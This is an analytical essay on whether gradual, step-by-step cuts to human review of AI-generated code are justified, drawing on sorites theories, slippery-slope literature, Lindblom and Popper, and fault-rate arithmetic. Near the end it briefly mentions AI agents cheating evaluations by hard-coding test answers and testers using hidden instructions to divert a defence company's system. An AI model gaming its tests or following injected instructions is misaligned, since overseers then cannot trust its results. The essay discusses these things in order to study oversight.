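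On this theory, each instance of the tolerance premise is true while someone is considering it, but the general premise is false. Graff accepts that there is always a boundary somewhere, so she is an epistemicist of a kind. The philosopher Diana Raffman has a related explanation. If one of two neighbouring arrangements is adequate, so is the other, provided they are judged together. People mistake this for the claim that the same holds when each is judged by itself.

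Of the four theories, this one is the most relevant to how companies approve review steps. Graff and Raffman expect any two neighbours to seem alike when they are compared as a pair, so the manager would probably find arrangements 8 and 9 equally adequate. But the manager might well judge arrangement 9 differently if it came up by itself or next to full review.

If comparing neighbours makes them count as alike, comparing every pair in the series would seem to make arrangement 13 as adequate as arrangement 0. Graff replies that nobody can actively compare so many pairs at once. She also argues that never drawing a distinction would defeat the purpose of having the word, and that this would be worse than the trouble of drawing one somewhere. Similarly, a company that wants review to stop faults can save effort by ignoring any one small difference, but ignoring them all would defeat the purpose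 of review.

*Context, interest relativity and the sorites* (Stanley 2003) criticises both Graff's theory and the view that a vague word's meaning shifts with context along the series. One of Stanley's objections to the context view uses a sentence like "if the first is a heap, then the second is too, and if the second is, then the third is". The word "heap" occurs only once, so its meaning shouldn't be able to shift, yet the argument is just as tempting. Raffman replies that "that elephant is big, and so is that flea" makes sense although the standard for "big" changes halfway through.

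Others object that Raffman's theory describes how people judge a series but doesn't address the paradox itself, which is about heights or colours whether or not anyone is judging them. That may be a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but it hardly matters here because the concern is entirely with people's judgments. A bigger weakness is that Graff supports her account with imagined cases, which are persuasive but don't show how managers behave.

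### The forced march

In the forced march, someone has to judge every arrangement in turn, and the verdict must change somewhere between 0 and 13. If it changes at arrangement 8, a critic can ask why it didn't change at 7 or 9, and nothing about arrangement 8 explains why.

In her later theory, Raffman answers the critic directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a vague word has many permissible stopping places and no boundary. Going down a list of ages from 90 to 50, one speaker may stop saying "old" at 70 one day and at 65 on another, while a second speaker may stop at 67. Every speaker has to stop before 50. Each stopping place is arbitrary, but neither speaker is making a mistake, and neither can rightly accuse the other of one.

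A manager who refuses the eighth step could use this answer. If someone objects that the seventh step was the same size, the manager can admit that refusing the seventh or the ninth would have been just as reasonable. The choice of the eighth step is then arbitrary, but that doesn't make refusing it wrong. Requiring the manager to prove first that the eighth step is special would set a standard that no speaker of a vague language could meet. Some philosophers object that the theory makes truth depend on something that varies even when the speaker, time, purpose and standards are fixed. The manager's answer needs only the weaker claim that people can stop applying a word at different points and still all be using it correctly.

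In her earlier work, Raffman also hypothesized that when speakers switch, their view of the previous case changes too. A manager who refuses to move from arrangement 7 to arrangement 8 might then start to think arrangement 7 is inadequate as well. Colleagues could see this as inconsistent, since the manager approved arrangement 7 only last quarter. If Raffman is right, managers who refuse a further cut will often also want to restore some of the review that the company has already cut.

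Stopping is easier in real approvals than in a forced march because the manager can decline to give a verdict, which leaves the current arrangement in place. But it is also harder, because the questions come months apart and perhaps to different people, so nobody may realise that the questions form a series.

### Why a small step needs its own justification

Epistemicists, supervaluationists and Graff all count the tolerance premise as false, and Edgington gives its general form a verity of 0. Some philosophers who allow a third status between true and false say only that the premise isn't true. The linguist and philosopher Hans Kamp accepts every instance of it as true but rejects the generalisation. A few logicians keep the premises and deny that the conclusion follows. None of these views supports a manager who goes from full review to no review by repeating that a small step can't matter.

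Despite this result, someone who proposes step 2 in the supervaluationist example may be right that it leaves review adequate, because steps 1 to 4 don't cross the line on any of the five ways of being precise. But their reason has to be something specific to step 2, such as the AI's record on the work that engineers will no longer read. It can't be the size of the step, because all thirteen steps are the same size.

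Steps 10 to 13 don't cross the line either, because review is already inadequate before they begin, yet they remove all the checking that is left. So knowing that a step doesn't cross the line tells a manager little about how much checking it removes, and a manager who asks only whether review is adequate could miss most of the loss.

### The argument run backwards

The same reasoning applied in reverse, from arrangement 13 up to arrangement 0, shows that no amount of review is enough, even reading every change.

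Philosophers have known since antiquity that sorites arguments come in pairs. Anyone who accepts both arguments about review has to say that every review arrangement is adequate and that none is. The philosophers Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler accepted only the negative half, and concluded that there are no heaps and no bald people. The equivalent conclusion about review would be that nobody's work is ever adequately reviewed. That wouldn't help anyone choose between arrangements, because all of them would be inadequate.

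The paradox by itself therefore supports neither the defender of reductions who says that a small cut in review can't matter nor the opponent who says that a small addition can't help.

Both arguments need a clear case to start from, and people may disagree about those cases. Someone might doubt that reading every change is adequate because tired engineers miss too many faults. That doubt rests on evidence about engineers, and the backwards argument doesn't strengthen it. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI is reliable enough to need no review has to show that it is.

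In practice, whether review loosens or tightens depends on which changes people propose. In a company under pressure to save time, most proposals will be for small cuts, so a habit of approving small changes with little scrutiny will loosen its review. In a company that adds a check after every incident, the same habit would keep lengthening the list of checks, each too minor to be worth opposing.

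### Whether "adequately reviewed" is a tolerant word

Some philosophers treat the tolerance premise as part of what certain words mean. The case is strongest for observational words, which Michael Dummett defined as words that people can apply just by using their senses. If two patches of colour look exactly alike, a word that depends only on how things look should apply to both or to neither. But a chain of patches, each looking just like the next, can lead from red to orange. Dummett concluded that the rules for such words are inconsistent.

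Crispin Wright also took seriously the idea that the rules for such words require tolerance, but he was not persuaded that this makes language inconsistent. In *Wang's Paradox* (2007), he writes that Dummett's conclusion seems desperate at first, and he suspects that it doesn't follow from Dummett's argument.

"Adequately reviewed" doesn't seem to be an observational word. A person can see whether an engineer opened a change and clicked "approve", but judging whether the reviewers stop enough faults takes a count of the faults and a decision about how many are too many. Two arrangements can look the same to a manager and have different catch shares, and that difference would be a good reason to approve one and refuse the other. The argument for tolerance in colour words therefore doesn't apply here. It might still apply to a manager who sees engineers reading code and concludes that the review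 is adequate, because that manager is judging by appearances.

A closer comparison is Graff's example of having enough coffee for someone's purposes. If Smith wants to make a drink to wake himself up, it seems that one grain could never make the difference between enough and not enough. But suppose he wants enough coffee grounds to tip a very sensitive balance with a stack of twenty quarters on the other side. Then one grain might easily make the difference, and nobody would be tempted by the tolerance premise. Since the word "enough" is the same in both cases, Graff concludes that the vagueness comes from Smith's purpose.

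Review is adequate when it is enough for some purpose. If a company only wants to keep its customers reasonably safe, every small cut in review will seem tolerable. But if it has promised them that no more than twenty faults a month will get past review, the twenty-first breaks the promise. The company can therefore remove much of the vagueness by stating its purpose more exactly, for instance in a rule with a fixed limit.

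Such a rule may not settle what is really adequate. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people can resolve a borderline case by stipulating an answer, but Zeller argues in *Against Metaphysics by Fiat* that they can't. A company can adopt a limit without taking sides, because it only needs a point at which it will refuse the next step.

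## When slippery-slope arguments fail and when they hold

A manager who rejects the tolerance premise can still oppose the first cut in review because of what it may lead to. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman identify three parts in every slippery-slope argument: a first decision that seems acceptable, a later one that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely.

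Slippery-slope arguments differ mainly in how the first step is supposed to lead to the last. In a logical slippery slope, accepting the first step commits people to the last because no relevant difference separates one step from the next. This is the heap paradox again, and it has the same flaw. A causal slippery slope is a prediction about behaviour. Managers may have an excellent reason to allow one arrangement and forbid another, and still slide from the first to the second, so the causal argument can be right where the logical one fails.

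In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) catalogues how slippery slopes could happen in law and politics. His definition covers any case in which a decision you might find appealing materially raises the probability that other people will make one you oppose, even if that later decision remains unlikely.

### The sceptic's case

Suppose an engineer at the billing company opposes letting help-page changes merge without approval, because she expects that within three years nobody will check anything. The sceptic answers that an unchecked correction to a help page doesn't make anyone stop reading the billing code. For that to happen, people would have to propose a dozen further cuts and approve every one.

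Another reply is that people can stop. Volokh quotes a version from the philosopher Wilbren van der Burg, that if we can stop now, we can stop later when we need to, so we needn't stop yet. Rizzo and Whitman call a similar complaint the automaton objection, because the slippery-slope argument seems to treat future decision-makers as automata who can't resist doing the wrong thing. There are often good places to stop, too. The legal scholar Rick Hills, quoted in *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls such a place a "conceptual ledge" and says a careful theory can supply many natural ones. For the billing company, an obvious place to stop is between text that customers read and code that moves their money.

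In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette sees no need for a special argument about causal slippery slopes. On this view, if the first cut to human review made a disaster likely, a competent assessment of that cut would already count the risk against it. If it didn't, the disaster would be irrelevant. LaFollette thinks people find causal slippery-slope arguments suggestive even when the details are vague or missing. When one is cogent, he says, another argument can always capture its insight, and is usually preferable.

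It is also unclear why today's managers should overrule later ones. If managers three years from now approve the last cut in human review, they will presumably think it is a good idea, and they will know more about the AI than anyone does today. Rizzo and Whitman call this the presentism objection. The objection is especially strong for a technology that keeps improving.

If we rejected every step that might eventually lead to a bad one, we would reject nearly every reform. Volokh points out that creating a police department may lead to arming it, then to officers willing to shoot innocent people, and eventually to a police state. All of this has happened in some places, yet most people want a police department. The engineer's reasoning would also rule out adding review, since one required approval might lead to a company where even trivial changes need a committee to sign off.

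Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, makes a slippery-slope argument against using slippery-slope arguments. Such arguments assume that people are bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at keeping to the distinction between good and bad slippery-slope arguments. Anyone who starts using the good ones will end up using the bad ones, so nobody should use any.

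The legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote "Slippery Slopes" (1985), which Volokh calls the leading law review article on the subject. According to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, Schauer holds that a slippery-slope argument always depends on a prediction that doing the right thing now will in fact make the wrong thing more likely later. It isn't enough that the wrong thing could logically follow. The US government's power to tax would in theory allow it to take 100% of everyone's income, but it has no incentive to do so, and nobody opposes income tax for that reason. Schauer considers many slippery-slope claims exaggerated and puts the burden of proof on whoever makes one. The engineer therefore has to explain why a company that can draw a line at help pages today couldn't hold one later.

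### The arithmetic of thirteen steps

A chain of likely steps can still have an unlikely end. Suppose each of the thirteen steps from full review to none has an independent probability of 0.9 of following the one before, and a refusal ends the series. The probability of reaching the end is

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25

The engineer could be right that every single step is probable and still be wrong about the end three times out of four.

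This is a fair point against treating the end as inevitable, but a one-in-four chance of abolishing review is still worrying. Harm could also come well before review is abolished. In the earlier example, the company broke its promise to let no more than 20 faults escape a month when it took the fourth step. The probability of taking all four steps is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

The calculation also assumes that each proposal gets only one attempt. In most companies, a manager whose proposal is rejected can try again a few months later. With a second attempt at the same odds, the probability that a step passes rises to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and the probability that all 13 steps pass rises to 0.99¹³, or about 0.88.

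Independence is the weakest assumption, because it means that approving one step has no effect on the odds of the next. Suppose instead that each approval halves the chance that the company will refuse the following step. The probabilities of approval are then 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, and the probability of reaching the end is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

The first step is no likelier than before, but the end is more than three times as likely.

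Approvals can also be correlated without one causing another. Suppose nine companies in ten are so short of time that they approve every cut to review, while the tenth refuses every cut. Each step still has a 0.9 chance of being approved at a company picked at random, and 90% of companies end with no review. But the later approvals result from the shortage of time, not from the first approval, and the shortage would remain if an engineer blocked the first step. To justify refusing a step that is good in itself, the engineer has to show that approving it would change the odds of later approvals.

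### When the next step gets cheaper

Volokh grants that slippery slopes are unlikely when people are fully rational, have unlimited time to decide, and have "single-peaked" preferences. With single-peaked preferences, people who favour either extreme would rather have the middle than the opposite extreme. Moderates can therefore side with the reformers to reach the middle, then with the traditionalists to stay there. Many of the slippery-slope mechanisms he describes work because one of those conditions fails.

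His clearest example involves street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want plain cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60% want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition. Three in ten of those who like cameras in either form oppose them as too expensive. A proposal for the full system therefore fails with 42% of the vote, while a proposal for plain cameras passes with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, their expense is no longer an objection, and 60% vote to add the archives and face recognition. The voters who wanted only plain cameras now have the outcome they most opposed, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

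At the billing company, the corresponding purchase might be an automated checker and a system for undoing bad changes, both built so that help pages can merge without approval. Extending them to the billing code would then cost very little. Executives who would never have paid to automate all the checking would already have done so, and the case for the extension would be stronger without any new evidence that the checker works on billing code. This doesn't happen if every extension needs its own expensive tests. The company can find out by estimating the cost of the second cut in review before and after the first. Volokh notes that a government could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Similarly, a company could build a checker that can't read the billing code.

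A middle position can also fail because too few people want to keep it. In another of Volokh's examples, some voters would prefer marijuana to be legal, but if it is illegal they want the law strictly enforced, because they think ignored laws breed contempt for the law. An engineer might likewise prefer careful review to none, but prefer none to having to click "approve" on changes that nobody has time to read. If one cut turns review into a formality, this engineer will support abolishing it. Anthropic decided to replace permission prompts that many users seemed to approve by reflex, partly for a similar reason. Volokh adds in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that a rule that draws fine distinctions may be too burdensome to run or too easy to misapply. A company could check whether a proposed arrangement has these problems by asking its staff to rank full review, the proposal and no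 review. If few put the proposal last, it should be fairly stable.

### When approval changes what people think

People who lack the time to study a question often treat the existing rule as evidence of the right answer. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. He conjectures that it is most influential where few people already feel strongly, the subject is complex, and people trust the institution that made the rule. Rules for merging code seem to meet all three conditions.

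Whether one decision leads to another also depends on what people infer from the first. From a camera that photographs drivers running red lights, some people might conclude that the government may photograph offenders, and others that it may record anything in public. Similarly, if people accept the help-page rule because mistakes in help pages do little harm, it supports relaxing review only for other changes where mistakes do little harm. But it supports relaxing review of anything if they remember it as proof that the agent is trustworthy.

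Attitudes sometimes change because people have learned something. If auditors check two hundred unreviewed help pages and find no serious errors, everyone should trust the agent more with help pages, and the presentism objection is a good one in that case. It is more worrying if confidence grows because the company approved something. To check for this, the company could ask its engineers whether billing code needs a human approver, once before the help-page rule and again a few months later, before anyone has seen an audit. If their answers stay the same, the rule hasn't changed their attitudes.

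### When nobody contests a small change

Volokh asks the reader to imagine a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. The rifles are rare, the reader knows nobody who owns one, and nobody claims the ban would affect crime much. Most people wouldn't care, and they would be sensible not to spend much time on it. They might defer to whichever institutions they usually trust. Someone who fights the ban also risks looking like an extremist. Journalists lose interest too, because the sixth or seventh change in a sequence is less newsworthy than the first.

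Some campaigners rely on small steps to reach a larger goal. Volokh quotes Barbara Fass, then mayor of Stockton, California, who supported gun bans and said they had to come one step at a time. She thought her opponents feared that people would notice only after the law had gone further than most Americans wanted.

A software company might hold a meeting about its first cut in review but mention the seventh only in a line of the release notes. An engineer who objects to the seventh would have to argue with colleagues about a single setting. Volokh points out that this kind of indifference to small changes helps whichever side has more determined supporters or the backing of trusted institutions. In a company that is short of engineers' time, that will usually be the side that wants less review.

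A company could test whether managers accept cuts to human review because each cut is small. It could show one group of managers four cuts in a single proposal and another group the same four cuts one after another. If both groups accept the same total reduction, the small size of each cut doesn't explain why managers accept them.

### When an approval becomes a precedent

Rizzo and Whitman discuss a federal appeals court's decision about Skokie, Illinois, which had tried to stop a group of Nazis from demonstrating. The court reasoned that if a town could ban speech because it caused Holocaust survivors "psychic trauma", it could also ban speech that caused anger, then unrest, then mere dispute. The judges were predicting which cases later courts would consider similar to this one.

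The prediction can be right even if a good distinction exists. Schauer, quoted by Volokh, observes that the person who has to apply a principle may not be the one who formulated it. The legal scholar Eric Lode (1999), quoted by LaFollette, has written about how people come to treat closely related cases alike. Volokh suggests that busy judges who see liability in four similar cases will quickly assume that it applies to everything in between, and be sceptical only of the case that stands out. Schauer's point is another answer to the claim that "we" can always stop later, because even if the engineer who approves the help-page rule could stop, someone else may be deciding by then.

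Companies have no legal duty to follow their own past decisions, so precedent should influence them less than it influences courts. *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (2023) reports that several authors consider slippery-slope arguments about court precedent valid and sometimes strong. But a second team at a company may well ask why it still needs approvals when the help-page team doesn't. If the company's records show that proposals citing an earlier approval succeed no more often than comparable proposals that don't, precedent has little influence there. Frequent refusals of cuts that closely resemble approved ones would also suggest this.

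### Momentum, and who is left to object

Legislators rarely know how powerful a lobby is, so they guess from its recent wins and losses. After the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters announced that the gun lobby no longer controlled Congress and began to expect further controls. Volokh calls this political momentum. It can keep legislators from opposing the next proposal even if they still dislike it, because they expect to lose and don't want to make an enemy.

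Something similar could happen if the managers who want less review win twice in a row. Engineers who think the third cut is dangerous might keep quiet because they assume it will pass. An anonymous survey would reveal this, since people would raise more objections there than in meetings. If the numbers match, momentum isn't suppressing dissent. As a remedy, Volokh suggests pairing proposals so that each side wins something. The company could relax approval for help pages while requiring a second approver for changes to payments.

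A decision can also change who takes part in the next one. In Volokh's example, half the voters own guns and 80% of them oppose a handgun ban, while 75% of the other half support it. Overall, 52.5% oppose the ban. A law that makes guns harder to buy then gradually reduces owners to 40% of voters, and 53% now support the ban, though neither group's views have changed. The same arithmetic applies to engineers who do and don't review the AI's work. If reviewers are the main defenders of review, each cut that moves some of them to other work leaves fewer opponents with a say in the next cut. This doesn't happen if former reviewers keep their say, or if reviewers value review no more than their colleagues do.

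### How good the evidence is

All these mechanisms are plausible, but Volokh illustrates them mostly with invented votes. He says he would have liked to use case studies, but it is usually very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. Gun confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it. Some decisions also make the next one less likely. Gun registration might energise gun owners, or work so badly that it puts people off gun control. Similarly, if a serious fault got past review after the first cut, it could stop further cuts, and AI companies have reversed some cuts.

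A shortage of documented slides doesn't prove the sceptic right, because a successful warning would leave no slide to document. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish slippery-slope arguments from slippery-slope events, and point out that a persuasive argument may prevent the event it predicts.

Companies can test whether one cut in review makes the next more likely more easily than legislatures can. A company with many teams could introduce the help-page rule in a randomly chosen half of them, then propose the same second cut to every team. If the teams with the rule approve the second cut more often, the first has made the second more likely. Comparing teams that have seen audit results with teams that haven't would help to separate slippage from learning.

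### What makes the argument convincing

In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) studied how people judge these arguments, which they treated as claims about probability that can be strong or weak. In their first experiment, probability had a robust effect on how participants evaluated the arguments. In the next two, arguments were stronger when similar items had been put in the same category. In a final, correlational experiment, participants' confidence in their own categorisations predicted how strong they thought an argument was, and this relationship depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were.

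Corner and colleagues attribute the results to how people reappraise category boundaries. The more alike the beginning and end of a slope are, the more likely they seem to belong in the same category. If a company starts calling an AI's check "review", it may become easier to call a system with no human checks fully reviewed. The finding also suggests that people won't be persuaded by a warning that the help-page rule leads to no review at all, because the two arrangements look so different. They might take a warning about the next two or three cuts more seriously.

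These findings also count against Enoch's proposal to give up slippery-slope arguments, since people evidently treat good and bad ones differently. But judging arguments in an experiment is probably easier than judging a colleague's prediction. People's judgments are also influenced by things unrelated to probability. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, cite research in which people found a slippery-slope argument more persuasive when its conclusion seemed to fit the person making it. None of these experiments measured whether the predicted slide would happen.

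### A test for a claimed slope

Anyone who claims that one cut in review will lead to others should be able to name a mechanism, explain why it will make stopping harder later than it is now, and give evidence for both. Someone who says only "If we stop approving help pages, soon nobody will check anything" has not named a mechanism, and the company can ignore the argument until someone does.

Suppose the engineer says instead that the company will move three of its five reviewers to other teams. She argues that the remaining two will fall behind, that the delays will strengthen the case for the next cut, and that restoring review will require hiring. This gives a mechanism and a reason why stopping gets harder. The staffing plan and the length of the queue after earlier moves would be evidence. LaFollette could rightly say that this is an ordinary argument about consequences, but those consequences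 include other people's later decisions, which an assessment of the help pages alone would leave out.

Even a well-supported slippery-slope argument doesn't always justify refusing the first step. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a good proposal only because they fear a bad one will follow. A constitutional right that blocks the bad proposal can make the good one safe to accept. Similarly, if the company credibly committed to human approval of every change to the billing code, the engineer could support the help-page rule.

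A pairwise rule that lets each step increase escaped faults by up to 20% also creates a slippery slope. The company would refuse to go from 10 escaped faults a month to 14 in one step, but it would accept 14 after approving 12, because the second increase is measured from 12. Anyone can verify this from the rule itself, without assumptions about psychology or office politics.

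## The case for judging each step against current practice

A manager can accept this arithmetic and still think it right to judge each proposal against current practice. If the manager refuses a step, the company carries on as it does now rather than going back to how it worked three years ago. The effect of the decision is therefore only the difference between the proposed arrangement and the current one. Anyone who wants the old arrangement back can propose it, and the manager can compare that with current practice too.

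The old arrangement is often no longer practical. In the earlier example, an AI made 10,000 changes a month and engineers read all of them. At half an hour per change, that took 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 31 full-time engineers. If the AI now makes 40,000 changes a month, the same review would take 125 engineers. For a company that employs 31, knowing that a proposal is worse than full review is little help in deciding whether to adopt it.

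The company also has its best data on current practice. It can try the proposal on half of this month's changes and keep the current arrangement for the other half, with the same AI doing the same kinds of task. Any difference in escaped faults is then due to either the change in review or chance. A comparison with the company's first month can't isolate the effect of review, because the company may since have switched models or given the AI harder work. Drug researchers have a similar problem when they compare a new trial with an old one and medical care has improved in between.

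A moving reference can also become stricter. Suppose the company cuts its escaped faults from 10 a month to 6. With a 20% margin, pairwise comparison lets the next step raise the number to about 7. A fixed baseline of 10 with the same margin would let it rise to 12, so the company could double its escaped faults in one decision and still meet the rule.

### Lindblom and Popper on small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the general argument for working this way in 1959. *The Science of 'Muddling' Through* begins with an official who has to set policy on inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, rate every possible outcome and compare every policy, including the abolition of all markets, but that would take an enormous amount of inquiry. Alternatively, the official could aim mainly to keep prices level and disregard most other values for the moment. Lindblom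 called the second method "successive limited comparisons", according to the University of Utah course notes *Muddling Through*.

Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), a blog post about US defence procurement, quotes Charles Lindblom's four reasons for thinking that small changes avoid serious lasting mistakes. First, past steps show what similar steps are likely to do. Second, nobody has to make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because no single step has to settle the matter. Third, each step tests the predictions behind the one before. Fourth, people can often correct an error fairly quickly. For example, a company that has stopped approving changes to its help pages has learned much more about what would happen if it stopped approving translations than about what share of all changes its engineers should read in 2030.

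The philosopher Karl Popper held a similar view. His "piecemeal engineer", described in a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted in an Econlib essay, makes small adjustments, compares the expected results with the actual ones, and avoids reforms too complex for anyone to separate causes from effects. In another passage, on the website leontrolski, Popper writes that when a plan for a single institution goes wrong, "the damage is not very great". He adds that it is far easier to establish that people are suffering now than to reason about an ideal society.

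These arguments support taking small steps better than they support judging each step only against current practice. Lindblom and Popper both argued against comprehensive planning. *Incrementalism* (2015), a reassessment of Lindblom, separates his critique of comprehensive analysis from his positive argument for incrementalism and concludes that the critique has held up well. But looking up how many faults escaped review three years ago requires no comprehensive plan or predictions. A company could follow Lindblom's advice to take small steps and still compare the total change with its starting point.

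Lindblom also thought that policy-makers reconsider what they want as they go along, and this does favour a moving reference. A company may discover that its customers barely notice one kind of fault and are furious about another, in which case its original baseline counts the wrong faults. This is a good reason to change the baseline, but it is hard for the company itself to tell whether it has learned what matters or has just got used to what it has.

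Small steps also have a mixed record. The Econlib essay cites the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, who argue that American health care took its present form through piecemeal reform, as each new policy created problems for the next to fix. Acquisition Talk favours incremental methods and blames the Pentagon's troubles on rigid plans. Yet it says that once a weapons programme is approved, almost any change is acceptable if it appears to result from a technical or cost problem in carrying out the plan. It also suggests that the government probably would not have chosen the F-35 fighter in 2001 if it had known how the programme would turn out. This resembles a local-comparison trap, although it arose in an institution that had tried to settle everything in advance.

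According to Econlib, piecemeal engineering works when feedback is quick and accurate, next year's work resembles last year's, and the people who get the feedback have an incentive to act on it. Reviewing an AI's code meets the first condition better than running a health system does, since a broken build shows up within minutes. It often fails the second condition, because a new model may make different mistakes from the old one.

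### Practitioners who expect to step back gradually

Some people who build systems with AI expect human review to shrink step by step. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry told them that people should always be in the loop at the start, but that the industry can "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. Practitioners in educational technology and software modernisation described the same path, and an architect of driver-assistance systems expected AI to take over much of the routine checking. The software-modernisation practitioner also said that he doesn't trust AI at all and relies on checks outside the model.

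So far, this gradual reduction in review is mostly an expectation. Bosch and colleagues found that review before action was still generally the default, and that few organisations had moved to monitoring with occasional intervention. One bank in the study requires a person in the loop for every AI system, and national law requires a defence company to keep people responsible for lethal decisions. The researchers chose interviewees for variety and experience, so the study can't show how common the expectation is. It also doesn't test whether reducing review gradually is safe.

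The underwater-vehicle consultant also described a case in which engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a test environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its automatic shut-off. He concluded that the engineers had bypassed the method, not that the extra autonomy was a mistake. His incremental method requires new tests for every step, which is more demanding than approving a step because the last one went well.

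The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also favours graduated autonomy, in which developers use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval. Because people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, it advises organisations that use an agent to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. A company can follow this advice with or without pairwise comparison, because it can compare an agent's record with last quarter's or with its first year's.

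### Fewer approvals and better ones

Defenders of current practice as the baseline also argue that cutting some review can improve the review that remains. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both warned the US government about users who approve prompts by reflex. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes a month, and hurried engineers review them all and catch 70% of the serious faults. Of those changes, 8,000 are routine and contain 10 serious faults, while the other 2,000 contain 90. The engineers catch 70 faults and miss 30. The company then stops reviewing the routine changes, and the engineers spend the time they save on the rest. All 10 faults in the routine changes now escape, but if the engineers catch 90% of the faults in the rest, they miss only nine, and 19 escape in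 total. The engineers review a fifth as many changes as before, but the share of serious faults they catch rises from 70% to 81%.

A rule that protected the number of changes people read would have blocked this improvement, whereas a pairwise comparison of escaped faults would allow it. The step reduces escaped faults as long as the engineers catch more than 78% of the faults in the changes they still read, which depends on their keeping the saved time for review. If the company moves them to other work in that time and they still catch 70%, 37 faults escape instead of 30. The company also has to be right about which changes are routine. It can't repeat the gain indefinitely, because once it has dropped the low-value approvals, the next cut removes reading that stops more faults.

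### When the AI improves as review shrinks

In the original 10,000-changes example, the AI stayed equally prone to error, so escaped faults rose by 20% at every step. Now suppose that the AI's own serious faults fall by 20% at each step, because the company keeps adopting better models. As before, each step multiplies the fraction of faults that review misses by 1.2. The number of escaped faults therefore changes by a factor of

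1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

and falls by 4% a step.

| Steps taken | AI's serious faults a month | Catch share | Faults stopped | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 79% | 32.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 57% | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 6.9 | 11% | 0.7 | 6.1 |

Defenders count this as success because fewer faults reach customers, and those are the faults that harm them. Review has also become a poor use of time. At the start, the engineers spent about 56 hours reading for every fault they stopped. If they still read everything after the twelfth step, they would spend about 800.

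Critics can answer that if the company had kept the original review, only 0.7 faults a month would get through with the improved AI, instead of 6.1. The company has indeed used most of the AI's improvement to reduce review, but that might be sensible. Whether stopping five more faults a month is worth thousands of hours of review each month depends on how much damage those faults do.

The critics' more serious complaint is that the company now depends on the AI continuing to make few serious faults. If a new version went back to making 100 a month, 89 would get past review, compared with 10 under the original review. The company would at least notice a change that large, because its reviewers would be catching about 11 faults a month instead of fewer than one.

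They would have much more trouble noticing a smaller decline. Suppose the AI's faults doubled from 6.9 a month to 13.7. The reviewers would stop an average of 1.5 faults a month instead of 0.7. The company would need about 16 months of counts from before the decline and 16 from after it for that difference to reach two standard deviations. With full review, two months on each side would be enough.

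Reports from customers could reveal the decline sooner. If customers reported every escaped fault, two months of reports from each side of the change would also be enough, though the faults would already have caused harm. If they reported only one in ten, the company would need about 20 months from each side. So critics are right that the company might be unable to tell that the AI got worse, provided the decline is moderate and most escaped faults stay hidden.

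The good result in the table also depends on how the company makes its comparisons. If it compares the months before and after each step, it sees a 4% fall in escaped faults, but this combines the effect of looser review with the effect of a better AI. If it instead tested the old and new review arrangements side by side with the same AI, the looser one would let 20% more faults through every time. A company that allowed no increase in escaped faults (a margin of zero) would approve all twelve steps using the first method and none using the second. Popper's piecemeal engineer would have to choose the second, because he wants to disentangle causes from effects.

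A fixed baseline of 10 escaped faults a month would also have allowed all twelve steps. Only a baseline for the share of faults caught would have blocked them. People who disagree about this company may therefore disagree about what to measure, rather than about whether to compare each step with the present or the past.

### What the position has to assume

Anyone who defends the cuts because the AI is improving needs a measure of improvement that doesn't come from the review being cut. The number of faults engineers stop can't be that measure, because it would have fallen from 90 a month to 11 over the twelve steps even if the AI hadn't improved at all. Engineers could instead read a random sample of changes thoroughly, however much ordinary review is cut. But the better the AI gets, the bigger the sample has to be. After the twelfth step, 500 randomly chosen changes would contain a serious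 fault only about once every three months.

Automated tests can help if the AI doesn't control them. One practitioner interviewed by Bosch and colleagues said that evaluations have to check whether agents are cheating, for example by hard-coding a test's expected answers. Another, a telecoms architect, wanted one AI system to write the code and a different one to write the safeguards, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work.

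The company also has to be able to reverse a step. Otherwise, Lindblom's fourth reason, that people can correct errors quickly, doesn't hold. At the defence company in the interviews, testers used hidden instructions to make a system "talk about puppies instead of ships", and the company could fix it only with a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned. Restoring human review can be just as hard. The interviewee from the bank said that employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the ability to judge its output. A company could therefore reinstate a review rule quickly but have nobody left who can review well.

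Finally, the worst faults have to show up in the data before the next decision. A development lead at a company that supplies crew-planning systems to airlines told Bosch and colleagues that AI was most valuable in handling disruptions as they happen, where feedback takes seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. Rare faults can take far longer to appear. Suppose one change in 100,000 contains an escaped fault that wipes out customers' payment records. At 10,000 changes a month, a company that decides every quarter would see no such fault in about three out of every four quarters. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 changes without one. That would take 30 months, during which the company could take ten more quarterly steps.

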